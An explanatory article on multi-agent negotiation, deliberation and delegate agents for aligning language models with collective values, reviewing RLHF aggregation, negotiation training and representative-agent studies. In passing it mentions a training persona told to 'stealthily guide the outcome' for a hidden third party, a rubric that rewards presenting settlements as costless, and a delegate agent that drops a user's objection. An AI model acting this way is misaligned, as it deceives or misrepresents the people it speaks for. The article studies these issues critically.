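# Multi-agent deliberation for collective value alignment in large language models

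## What it means for an AI's answer to reflect collective values

Multi-agent deliberation is a family of methods in which several language models, or several copies of one model, discuss a contested question before settling on an answer. People who work on these methods hope the answer will reflect the values of many people better than one model could alone. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Alignment is the work of making these models act in line with human intentions and values. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into a normative half, deciding which values a system should follow, and a technical half, getting the system to follow them. The two are hard to separate because any method of training a model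 on many people's judgments also determines whose judgment the model follows when they disagree, whether or not anyone intends it to.

### How a model learns what people prefer

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B at this stage of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then produced rambling text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

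Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main ways of turning a language model into an assistant, has three steps. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

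A model can also compare answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant trained to be harmless without any human labels of harm. People supplied a short list of principles, and a model judged which answers followed them better. AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper: Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. But the resulting answers reflect the values of whoever wrote the principles, plus any leanings the judging model already had.

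### Where the disagreement goes

Scoring each answer with a single number works well enough when people mostly agree on what a good answer is, but less well when they disagree. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer X to answer Y as 1/(1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))), where r is the reward. The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as X's reward rises further above Y's.

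Suppose 80 people out of 100 prefer X and the other 20 prefer Y. The formula fits a reward gap of ln 4, about 1.39, between X and Y. It would fit the same gap if all 100 people were wavering, each choosing X four times out of five, even though that group has no minority with a settled preference for Y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method assumes the people who compare answers are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth.

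The last training step can then make things worse. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by e raised to the reward gap times β, a setting that controls how hard the developers push towards high reward. If a model starts out giving X and Y equally often, training with β at 1 makes it give X four times for every Y, which matches the population. With β at 3 the ratio is 64 to 1, so the model rarely gives Y even though a fifth of people prefer it.

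Who loses by this depends on who rated the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. So the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates a general result that they prove. Even though the company never chose a voting rule, this kind of training ranks answers by one called Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins.

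In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, though this includes differences of a single point, such as a 4 and a 5. Ratings also varied by demographic group in ways that random noise would not explain. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

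Developers usually reduce a split vote to a single majority label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains. At best, disputed pairs then end up with a smaller gap in reward between the two answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that disagreement does not reliably shrink this gap. The reward models it tested gave disputed pairs about the same gap as agreed ones, even when the training data included every individual label.

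Some views are lost before rating begins because none of the answers on offer express them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers that leaned towards different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 leading models of the time, when writing in English, clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of human preference scores. Newer models may do better or worse, but if all four answers on offer are secular, a religious rater has no way to record a preference for a religious one.

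This explains why people looked for alternatives to a single reward, but it doesn't prove that several models are needed. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes ways a single model could be pluralistic, such as by presenting the whole range of reasonable answers.

### Four ways to settle one dilemma

An agent is a language model with a role and instructions that takes turns in an exchange with other agents or people. Its persona describes the person, group or goal it has to speak for or act as. A persona can be as short as "minimise costs" or as detailed as an invented life story. Collective values are what a group of people with differing values would endorse together, under some stated rule or procedure for combining their views. The rule is an important part of the definition because a different rule can give the same people different collective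 values.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) train models on dilemmas such as which of two critical patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, a young parent or an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. Suppose three agents representing a nurse, a hospital lawyer and a patients' advocate have to decide.

They could vote. Each names a patient, and the majority wins. But nobody hears any reasons or has a chance to change their mind.

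In multi-agent debate, each agent writes its own answer, then reads the other agents' answers and revises, usually for a few rounds. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most systems end with a majority vote, a ruling by a judge agent, or a consensus in which no agent objects. This set-up assumes that there is a best answer and that the agents are trying to find it.

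Negotiation starts from conflicting aims. The lawyer's agent argues for following the written protocol exactly, while the nurse's agent argues for room to improvise. They trade proposals until both accept one, and neither has to concede that the other was right. Under the proposal they accept, the parent gets the ventilator now, the hospital looks for a bed elsewhere for the scientist, and the doctors review the decision in 48 hours.

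Deliberation is an exchange of reasons in which the participants may change their views before the group answers. The nurse's agent might argue that a hospital should never rank patients by their usefulness to others. The advocate's agent, which had favoured the scientist, might then agree, or might keep its view but better understand why the others reject it. A deliberation can still end in a vote, but the agents may vote differently from how they would have at the start.

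Researchers do not use the words "negotiation" and "deliberation" consistently. Anantaprayoon and colleagues use both for their procedure. "Negotiation" is the better word for it, since their two agents keep fixed personas and look for terms that both can accept.

### Three people, four priorities, 100 points

A written answer to the ventilator question is hard to score. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, when they had agents draft policy statements on how to govern swarms of AI agents. Across 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed in the earliest possible round, and the personas they represented were readily satisfied with the text. Because prose can be vague enough for everyone to accept, the researchers switched to budgets, where giving a point to one priority means taking it from another. One of their topics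 was privacy, with four priorities: consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data.

A small version of that task has three people, A, B and C, dividing 100 points among four priorities:

- A wants (70, 10, 10, 10).
- B wants (10, 70, 10, 10).
- C wants (10, 10, 40, 40).

Anthis and colleagues score the similarity between a person's budget and the group's as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. Identical budgets score 100, and budgets with no funding in common score 0. The budgets of any two of these three people score 40.

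The plain average of the three budgets is (30, 30, 20, 20). A's budget differs from it by 40, 20, 10 and 10, which add up to 80. Half of that is 40, so A's score is 60. B's differences are the same numbers in another order, and C's are four 20s, which also add up to 80. All three people therefore score 60, meaning the average is equally far from what each of them asked for.

| Group budget | A's score | B's score | C's score |
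|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 30, 20, 20), the average | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| (70, 10, 10, 10), A's own budget | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| (40, 40, 10, 10), a deal between A and B | 70 | 70 | 40 |

Every row adds up to 180, the highest total any budget can reach, so comparing total satisfaction cannot settle the choice between the average, a dictatorship of A and a pact that shuts C out. That choice requires a value judgment about how the group should share the disappointment. A rule that protects the worst-off person favors the average, while a negotiation in which two votes are enough could easily end in the pact.

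The score's second limit, which matters especially for deliberation, is that it measures the outcome against the budgets people stated beforehand. Suppose C learned during the discussion that existing law already covers the third priority, and would now happily move those 40 points elsewhere. A group budget that followed C's new view could score worse for C than one that ignored it.

### Two origins

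The hope that talking improves a collective decision comes from political theory. Joseph Bessette wrote of "deliberative democracy" in 1980, and the tradition's best-known figure is Jürgen Habermas, who argued that deliberation lets the "unforced force of the better argument" win out over coercion and bargaining power. Joshua Cohen argued that an outcome is legitimate if free and equal people could reach it by reasoned agreement. James Fishkin turned deliberation into a practical method, the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced briefings, talks in moderated small groups and then answers the survey again. Some theorists aim not for full agreement but for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options.

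Multi-agent debate has a separate and much younger history in computer science. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, as a way for people to oversee systems whose answers they could not check unaided. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model compare and revise their answers, with the aim of getting facts and arithmetic right. (OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" is a different thing, in which, as Lambert describes it, a single reasoning model learns to refer to written safety policies.)

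### Questions with and without a checkable answer

Tillmann reports that groups of debating agents often beat a single model at arithmetic, software development and summarising text. In nearly all of the work under review, though, success means matching an answer the test's makers already have.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if it has only suggestive evidence behind it, or the support of significant parts of the population. Arithmetic questions have correct answers, but the ventilator case and the three budgets have only reasonable ones.

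The difference matters because groups of models often succeed by checking and improving one member's answer, according to *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026). If one of three agents finds an error in a calculation, the other two can improve their answers by accepting the correction. But suppose that A's agent reads the other two budgets and cuts the first priority from 70 points to 30. It hasn't corrected an error. It may have learned something that A would also accept, or it may just have stopped representing A, and the transcript could look the same either way.

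Flechtner concludes that there is "no principled reason to expect the transfer" from checkable tasks to contested ones. That seems right, but it only means that evidence is missing, and discussion may still help with values. Many value questions also have factual parts, such as how likely each patient is to survive on the ventilator, and debate could help with those as it does with other checkable tasks.

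### Five views

People who accept the points above still disagree about what to build. Some would train models to negotiate. Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that most alignment methods train a model in isolation and give it no practice with parties whose aims conflict.

Anthis and colleagues favour delegate agents, each of which interviews one person and then speaks for that person in a discussion. They reason that people have too little time to attend every debate that affects them. Another proposal uses fewer resources by dropping the discussion among agents and giving the public's input to one capable model, either as principles to train on or as statements to weigh before it answers.

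Others would skip discussion and combine each person's view using an aggregation rule, a fixed formula such as a majority vote or an average. Reward models already do something like this implicitly, and Halpern and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly. Flechtner would leave deliberation to people and use language models as tools to support them.

Experiments can address much of this disagreement. If discussion adds nothing to the judgments agents would have made independently, the case for voting or averaging is much stronger. Delegate agents are useful only if they hold the views of the people they represent and keep them under pressure from other agents. Discussion might also push a group's moral verdict in a direction that none of its members chose, or give extra influence to whoever writes the cleverest instructions. All five camps also need a way to tell whether an outcome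 reflects collective values, and the three budgets suggest that this will take more than one number.

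## The case for training models to negotiate

Supporters of negotiation training want a model to learn to reconcile opposing values much as it learns mathematics, by attempting many problems and getting a score for each attempt. Developers can easily provide thousands of practice disputes if other models write them and score the results.

### Why aim for agreement

The case for training models to negotiate draws on contractualism, a family of views in moral and political philosophy on which people who want different things should ask what terms they would all agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should reason this way when their decisions affect people who disagree. People can then agree on terms without coming to share the same views, and no one can impose a view on the rest. An agreement counts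 only if each person expects to do better under it than under their best alternative, and if it is free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

Bringing everyone together to bargain is usually too slow and expensive. Levine and colleagues therefore suggest approximations, such as following a rule that came out of earlier bargains or having the AI simulate the negotiation. A model with practice in negotiating should be better at the simulation.

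They also give a formula for mutual benefit, the Nash product, which multiplies the gains each person makes over what they would have without a deal. It can distinguish the three budgets, which a simple total could not. Suppose A, B and C would each score 40 without a deal. The average budget scores 60 for everyone, so the gains are 20, 20 and 20 and the product is 8,000. A's own budget gives 60 × 0 × 0 and the pact between A and B gives 30 × 30 × 0, so both products are zero.

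However, the answer depends heavily on the fallback. If A already controlled most of the money and would score 60 without a deal, the budget with the highest product would give A's favourite priority about 43 points instead of 30. A's values haven't changed, but A has less to lose by walking away.

Language models seem to need practice at negotiating. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other. Deals picked at random from those both sides would accept would have been Pareto optimal about as often (1.1%). In 76.6% of deals, the agents even missed the best option on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

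### Collective Agency

Training by practice needs a score, and the score needs a goal. Researchers at the company Integral AI proposed one that they call Collective Agency. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, define it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". The idea comes from a self-published 2024 book by one of them, Jad Tarifi, who called it Freedom. It has four parts:

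- Knowledge is the expansion of perception and understanding.
- Benevolence is the commitment to support and empower other people's agency.
- Power is the capacity to carry out one's intentions.
- Vitality is the ability to renew, grow and endure.

An answer gets one score for all four together, because the researchers regard them as inseparable. Power without benevolence, for instance, would be tyranny.

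The researchers chose Collective Agency as the goal and did not ask any group of people to endorse it, although the name suggests a shared view. They argue that fitting many people's values into one fixed target lets a single outlook crowd out the others, whereas expanding everyone's capacity to act leaves people free to pursue their own values. This argument has some merit, since people of very different faiths and politics can all use more knowledge and more ability to act. But the goal isn't neutral, because someone who prizes obedience, or contentment with what they have, may not want a machine that treats endless growth as the aim of life.

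In the 2025 experiment, a single model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, trained itself. It wrote eight answers to each of a set of planning tasks, such as a family holiday for seven, scored them for Collective Agency, and learned from the scores. GPT-4.1, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs), preferred the trained model to the original in 87.2% of comparisons. But a model that scores its own answers can drift, so the researchers planned a version in which copies of the model with different objectives would have to negotiate.

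### One round of practice

Anantaprayoon and colleagues carried out that plan in 2026 with Qwen3-14B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 1,100 dilemmas. About 30% are high-stakes professional cases like the ventilator. Another 40% concern relationships, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner, who is also your friend, is having an affair. The rest concern everyday etiquette, such as a coworker taking credit for shared ideas.

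Gemini also wrote 50 personas in 25 opposed pairs. One pair sets minimal spending against heavy investment in the best resources, and another sets consensus against decisive leadership that overrides other people's opinions. A round of practice goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a dilemma and a pair of personas. It gives one persona to the model in training and the other to a frozen copy, which starts out identical but does not learn during the round.
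2. The two agents take turns proposing solutions. Their instructions are to advance Collective Agency, stay true to their own persona and take account of what the other agent seems to want. To save memory, they see only the last two turns of the conversation.
3. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether both agents have accepted the same concrete plan. Vague principles do not count, and neither does one agent giving in unwillingly. Without an agreement by the end of the seventh turn, the negotiation fails.
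4. If the agents agree, the model in training writes up the plan and the reasons for it. GPT-4o-mini scores this final text from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. A failed negotiation scores 0.
5. The program runs the same dilemma and personas eight times and uses the eight scores to update the model.

Training scores the final text but updates the model only on the dialogue that led to it. The researchers consider writing that text a fairly simple summarising task, and they wanted training to improve the negotiation before it. The whole process took about 110 hours on one graphics processor and used no human labels, which is much of its appeal.

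### How eight scores change the model

The update uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. Older methods need a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. This one compares several attempts at the same problem with their own average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes dialogues with a positive advantage more likely and dialogues with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

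Suppose the eight scores are 4, 4, 3, 5, 0, 4, 3 and 5, where the 0 is a failed negotiation. They add up to 28, so the mean is 3.5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 18 and average 2.25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2.25, or 1.5.

| Score | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 5 | +1.00 |
| 4 | +0.33 |
| 3 | −0.33 |
| 0 (no agreement) | −2.33 |

The failure pushes the model seven times as hard as a mediocre agreement that scores 3. It also raises the advantages of the mediocre agreements. If the fifth attempt had scored 4 instead of failing, the mean would be 4 and the standard deviation about 0.71. A score of 3 would then have an advantage of −1.41 instead of −0.33, and a 4 would have an advantage of zero. Because only relative scores matter, seven brilliant agreements that score 5 would each have the same advantage as seven poor ones that score 2, about +0.38, if the eighth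 attempt failed.

Failures made up only around 3% of the training negotiations, with an average advantage of −1.69. In about a quarter of cases, all eight scores were equal and the model learned nothing. In the remaining 72% or so, successful negotiations were compared with one another, so most of the training signal reflected the judge's view of the agreement's quality.

Still, the scoring rubric gives the model no credit for a justified refusal. A plan that reduces people's agency through coercion or dependency scores 1, higher than the 0 for an honest impasse. This is a serious departure from contractualism, where a deal has to be better for each party than their best alternative.

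Experiments on haggling over prices, where everyone's gains are known exactly, suggest that such details matter. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes training two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, and mostly learned to hold out for good terms. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the available gain as a buyer rose from 22% to 41%, but the larger model, as a seller, closed only 49% of possible deals, down from 97%.

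Training against GPT-4.1 with the same group-relative method then reversed both changes. The buyer's share fell to 20%, and the seller closed 99% of possible deals. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that gave nothing for the outcome whether a model sensibly walked away or accepted a losing deal, so a model could gain only by closing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer and rewarded it for the share of the gain it captured. Walking away earned zero reward, and going over budget earned a negative one. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which was followed by a phase of deadlock, and then learned to persuade sellers. It eventually captured more of the gain than models over ten times its size.

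So the same training method produced agents eager to reach a deal in one experiment and a hard bargainer in the other. Anantaprayoon and colleagues avoid hard bargaining because their agents share a score for the joint result, so no agent gains by forcing concessions from another. But the shared score also rewards an agent for defending its persona only to the extent that the judges notice.

### Results

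The evaluation used 100 new dilemmas, each with a new pair of personas, and 100 open-ended planning questions. It compared the negotiation-trained model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a version of Qwen3-14B trained alone using the 2025 method. GPT-5.2 read each pair of final texts in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same text both times. The models generated text both greedily, by always taking the most likely next word, and by sampling, which allows some randomness.

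| Comparison | What GPT-5.2 judged | Wins for the first model, greedy | Wins for the first model, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | Conflict resolution | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | Conflict resolution | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Single-agent against original | Conflict resolution | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Negotiation-trained against original | Collective Agency, dilemmas | 59.4% | 62.2% |
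| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | Collective Agency, dilemmas | 49.1% | 51.4% |
| Negotiation-trained against original | Collective Agency, open-ended questions | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | Collective Agency, open-ended questions | 38.4% | 40.4% |

The best evidence for training models to negotiate is the single-agent model's performance on conflict resolution. Training on its own towards Collective Agency made it worse at settling disputes than the original model. According to Anantaprayoon and colleagues, it tended to propose solutions that sounded right but were impractical. The negotiation-trained model clearly beat the single-agent model. Its lead over the original model is less certain, especially with greedy generation, where the standard deviation across three runs was almost 10 points.

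Negotiation brought no such advantage on Collective Agency, the quantity that the training scored. The two trained models tied on the dilemmas, and the negotiation-trained model lost to the single-agent model on open-ended questions. The dilemmas resemble the negotiation-trained model's training material and the open-ended questions resemble the single-agent model's, so each model did relatively better on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

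With greedy generation, negotiation training also cut the average number of rounds needed to reach agreement from 2.13 to 1.60. But the single-agent model needed only 1.73, and GPT-5.2 judged its resolutions to be worse than the original model's, so speed is a poor sign of quality even within this experiment. The researchers warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

During training, the share of evaluation negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. The worst score in each group of eight rose on average from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best scores approached the maximum of 5 by the middle of training. The model mostly learned to avoid bad negotiations. This may be why its lead over the original model was larger with sampling, which draws on a wider range of a model's possible answers.

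General abilities hardly changed. Accuracy went from 85.5% to 85.9% on instruction following and from 28.6% to 26.6% on graduate-level science questions. On two editions of the AIME mathematics competition, it rose from 28.3% to 30.5% and from 20.0% to 21.7%. Each edition has only 30 questions, so each gain is less than one question.

### The therapist's client

In one test dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting it would break confidentiality and end the therapist's career. One agent has to honour confidentiality and the other to pursue justice for the innocent prisoner.

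The confidentiality agent opens by suggesting anonymous reporting, among other options. The justice agent replies that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, as an act of restitution. The confidentiality agent welcomes this because the client would keep control of the decision. In the last message, the justice agent proposes adding legal consultation and anonymous reporting. The final text omits both and recommends guiding the client to confess.

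GPT-5.2 preferred this text to the other two models' texts, which relied on anonymous disclosure. It reasonably objected that an anonymous confession would do little to free a prisoner. It also criticized the original model for overpromising that the prisoner would go free, but the winning text contains the same promise, that its approach "ensures the innocent person is exonerated".

Encouraging the client to confess is a sensible first step, and perhaps what a good therapist would try, but it doesn't ensure the outcome the text describes, in which neither value is sacrificed. The client can refuse, and the therapist then still has to choose between the client's trust and the prisoner's freedom.

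The training rubric encourages this kind of writing by instructing the judge that Collective Agency is about synthesis, "where everyone wins more", and that compromise should not earn a high score. Some disputes have a solution that is better for everybody, and a negotiator should look for it. But in the three-person budget, no negotiator can give all three people what they asked for. A model rewarded for synthesis may learn to describe a settlement as if nobody had lost anything.

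### Whose values did the model learn?

Even if the model negotiates better, its answers may not reflect collective values, because no people supplied values in this experiment. Gemini wrote the dilemmas and personas, and GPT-4o-mini determined what counted as agreement and rated its quality.

Some of the personas are hard to recognise as values. One agent has to present the plan as a formal business memo while its opponent wants a casual conversation. In the pair with the lowest agreement rate, 82.5%, one agent wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted some randomness or chaos. Another persona has to "stealthily guide the outcome" to benefit a secret third party. Levine and colleagues' ban on deception would disqualify the resulting agreement.

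A defender could reply that the personas are only exercises. A human mediator can train on invented cases and then help real neighbours settle a dispute over a fence, and the model might likewise apply its skill to people whose views it has been given. That is probably the best reading of the project. Anantaprayoon and colleagues describe the trained model as a foundation for systems that support collective decisions, and say that people should remain responsible for the final choice. But the claim is then that the skill transfers from invented disputes to real ones, and testing it properly would mean asking people on both sides of a dispute whether they could accept the model's settlement. The researchers list human evaluation as future work, along with measuring how well a plan serves both agents' objectives.

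It is also unclear whether negotiation caused the gap in conflict resolution between the two models. The single-agent model was trained on everyday planning questions and scored its own answers, while the negotiation-trained model was trained on dilemmas and scored by GPT-4o-mini. Several technical settings also differed. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. The experiments lack a model trained alone on the same dilemmas, with both personas in its instructions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If that model resolved conflicts equally well, the second agent would be unnecessary.

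The researchers acknowledge that they ran no ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. They cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the opposed personas, the dilemmas, the negotiation or the training method. Conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt an answer because others have given it, could also partly explain quick agreement between two copies of one model.

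"Multi-agent deliberation for collective value alignment in large language models" compares its judges on 100 negotiations and reports a correlation of only 0.24 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and GPT-5.2's. The paper responds that negotiations GPT-4o-mini scored higher also got higher scores from GPT-5.2 on average, and that the group-relative method needs only the right order. This is a fair defence of the general direction of training, but the correlation is so weak that many individual comparisons must have put negotiations in the wrong order.

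### A third party

All of these negotiations were between two agents. Anantaprayoon and colleagues chose pairs because they make it easier to see which agent caused what. They expect larger groups to bring new difficulties, including coalitions like the pact between A and B that shut out C.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives who voted on plans with known payoffs. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at some group's expense. When all three had to agree, only two offers passed, and both left everyone better off.

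Ali then ran 60 games under the unanimity rule with Qwen3-Next-80B. A representative whose group stood to lose points voted no every time, and all three voted yes whenever a plan helped everyone. In these games, the parties decide whether they have agreed, and each has a known fallback if they do not. The negotiation training lacks both features. An outside judge declares the agreement, and failure scores zero.

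Vetoes stopped the bad deals, but the agent making the offer still rarely proposed good ones. Two of the four available plans would have helped everyone, so a random choice would have picked one of them in about 30 of the 60 games. The agent did so in only 6. When Ali added a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, which the agent could have worked out from the payoffs it already had, the number rose to 31. Negotiation training aims to teach agents to find plans that help everyone, but here a line of extra information achieved much of the improvement without any training.

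## The case for agents that speak for particular people

Delegate agents would speak for real people, unlike the agents in negotiation training, which work through invented disputes between invented parties. Their supporters start from a practical problem, which is that most people have no time to take part in the decisions that affect them. Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, points to Madrid, where residents could vote on how to spend about €30 million of public money, yet only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a website that asked the public about bills before the senate had run for over a decade and still drew only a few thousand votes per bill. Cities and senates can open more decisions to the public, but people have no extra time to study them, and an agent could take part in their place.

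The problem is worse in AI policy. Anthis and colleagues argue that some decisions about AI require technical training to understand, and that others depend on information that companies and governments cannot easily share with the public. A delegate agent could work with both the technical and the confidential material, provided it did not leak the latter.

### From voting twins to delegates

Hidalgo came up with augmented democracy in January 2018. Each citizen would have a "digital twin", a program that predicts how that person would vote on every bill before parliament. The twin would learn from surveys, from its owner's corrections and, if the owner agreed, from reading and shopping habits. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted the votes to be unofficial and non-binding, and admitted that the technology was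 not ready yet.

Language models made the idea testable. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 people made between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Its best model, a version of Llama 2, used facts such as age, education and politics to predict about 77% of the choices of people outside its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the approach to Swiss political parties, with agents modelled on individual lawmakers discussing a topic among themselves.

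Speaking for someone is harder than predicting their vote, because a discussion raises proposals that nobody asked them about. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) suggest that an agent represents you well if the group's decision is as good for you as it would have been had you taken part yourself. The agent doesn't have to copy your style, since style may not affect the decision. Sounding like you in each message isn't enough either, because small errors can build up over several exchanges. In the three-person budget, A's agent could argue quite differently from A and still represent A well, as long as the final division suited A as well as it would have if A had taken part.

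Jarrett and colleagues trained versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, to criticise draft statements in place of particular people. They used records of 1,662 discussions involving 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the people criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Replacing one person or the whole group with the trained agents caused little or no drop in approval of the final statement. However, another model estimated this approval, and the people themselves never saw the new statements.

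The outcome test can also pass an agent that leaves out a person's objection. One participant supported some kind of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller trained agent, writing in this person's place, omitted the warning and agreed with the draft, saying it "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger one included the warning. But Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediating model tended to disregard outlying criticisms, and both agents would pass the test if it would have disregarded this one too.

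### Types of people and actual people

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, builds agents that speak for types of people. The program picks a real respondent from a large US election survey and turns that person's background and political views into a persona. The user then chooses a structure that sets which agents read whose answers, and can add a moderator agent to sum up.

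In one experiment, ten agents with conservative personas listed what they would want from a solar-panel company, and a moderator turned the lists into short pitches. Twenty real conservatives compared these pitches with ones that GPT-4o wrote without personas, and they preferred the persona-based pitches in 88% of trials. In pilot runs, the model without personas had produced political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. The personas mostly asked for practical features. In two other experiments, which used Claude Sonnet, liberals preferred the Plurals version of a charter-school idea in 69% of trials and of a homeless-shelter proposal in 66%.

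These results suggest that it helps to base agents on particular people's lives instead of a label like "conservative". They are weaker evidence that discussion between agents helps, since the ten solar-panel agents never read one another's answers. The survey respondents also had not briefed the agents, did not know about them and could not correct them.

Habermolt, a public website, gives people that control (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site picks the winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements by how many agents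 rank one above the other. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, about 15 per agent. Few people would have written that many themselves, so delegation does seem to increase participation, as its supporters promise.

Most users did not check the results, though. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been content with what their agents wrote, but the agents seem to have drawn little on what they knew about their users. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with "Technical safety governance is". Across the site, such opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 (where 1 means the same content), compared with 0.649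 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. Only 33 opinions came from those interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### How the Google DeepMind process works

Anthis and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, put delegate agents in front of many more people in a study from November 2026. They call them "pluralistic agents". When the task is to divide a budget, the process has four steps:

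1. An agent presents the topic and its four priorities, and asks the person how to divide the money. It then asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. It may not ask for exact percentages.
2. Five agents, each representing a different person, enter a text chat under aliases. Every agent sends one message per round.
3. After each round, another agent called the Policy Writer drafts a budget that reflects the messages. It represents nobody, and its instructions favour no particular view. The agents respond to the draft in the next round.
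4. After the last round, the Policy Writer issues the final budget.

Each step is meant to fix a known weakness of human meetings. The interview comes first so that people form their own views before the first speaker can influence them. Taking turns stops talkative or high-status people from dominating, and the aliases hide each person's status. The draft gives the group one concrete text to argue about.

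The agents have strict instructions never to attribute to a person a view the person did not express. If the discussion disproves a reason the person gave, an agent may argue for a different position, but it must present this as what the person might think, not as a change of mind that has already happened. It also cannot accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf.

This last restriction leaves a lot of power with the Policy Writer. In Ali's bargaining games, a representative whose group stood to lose could vote no. Here nobody votes, and the Policy Writer alone sets the final numbers. Its instructions also call for real changes in each new draft, usually a shift of at least ten points in one or more priorities, unless the group clearly favours the current version. Some of the movement between drafts may therefore come from the instructions rather than from anybody's arguments.

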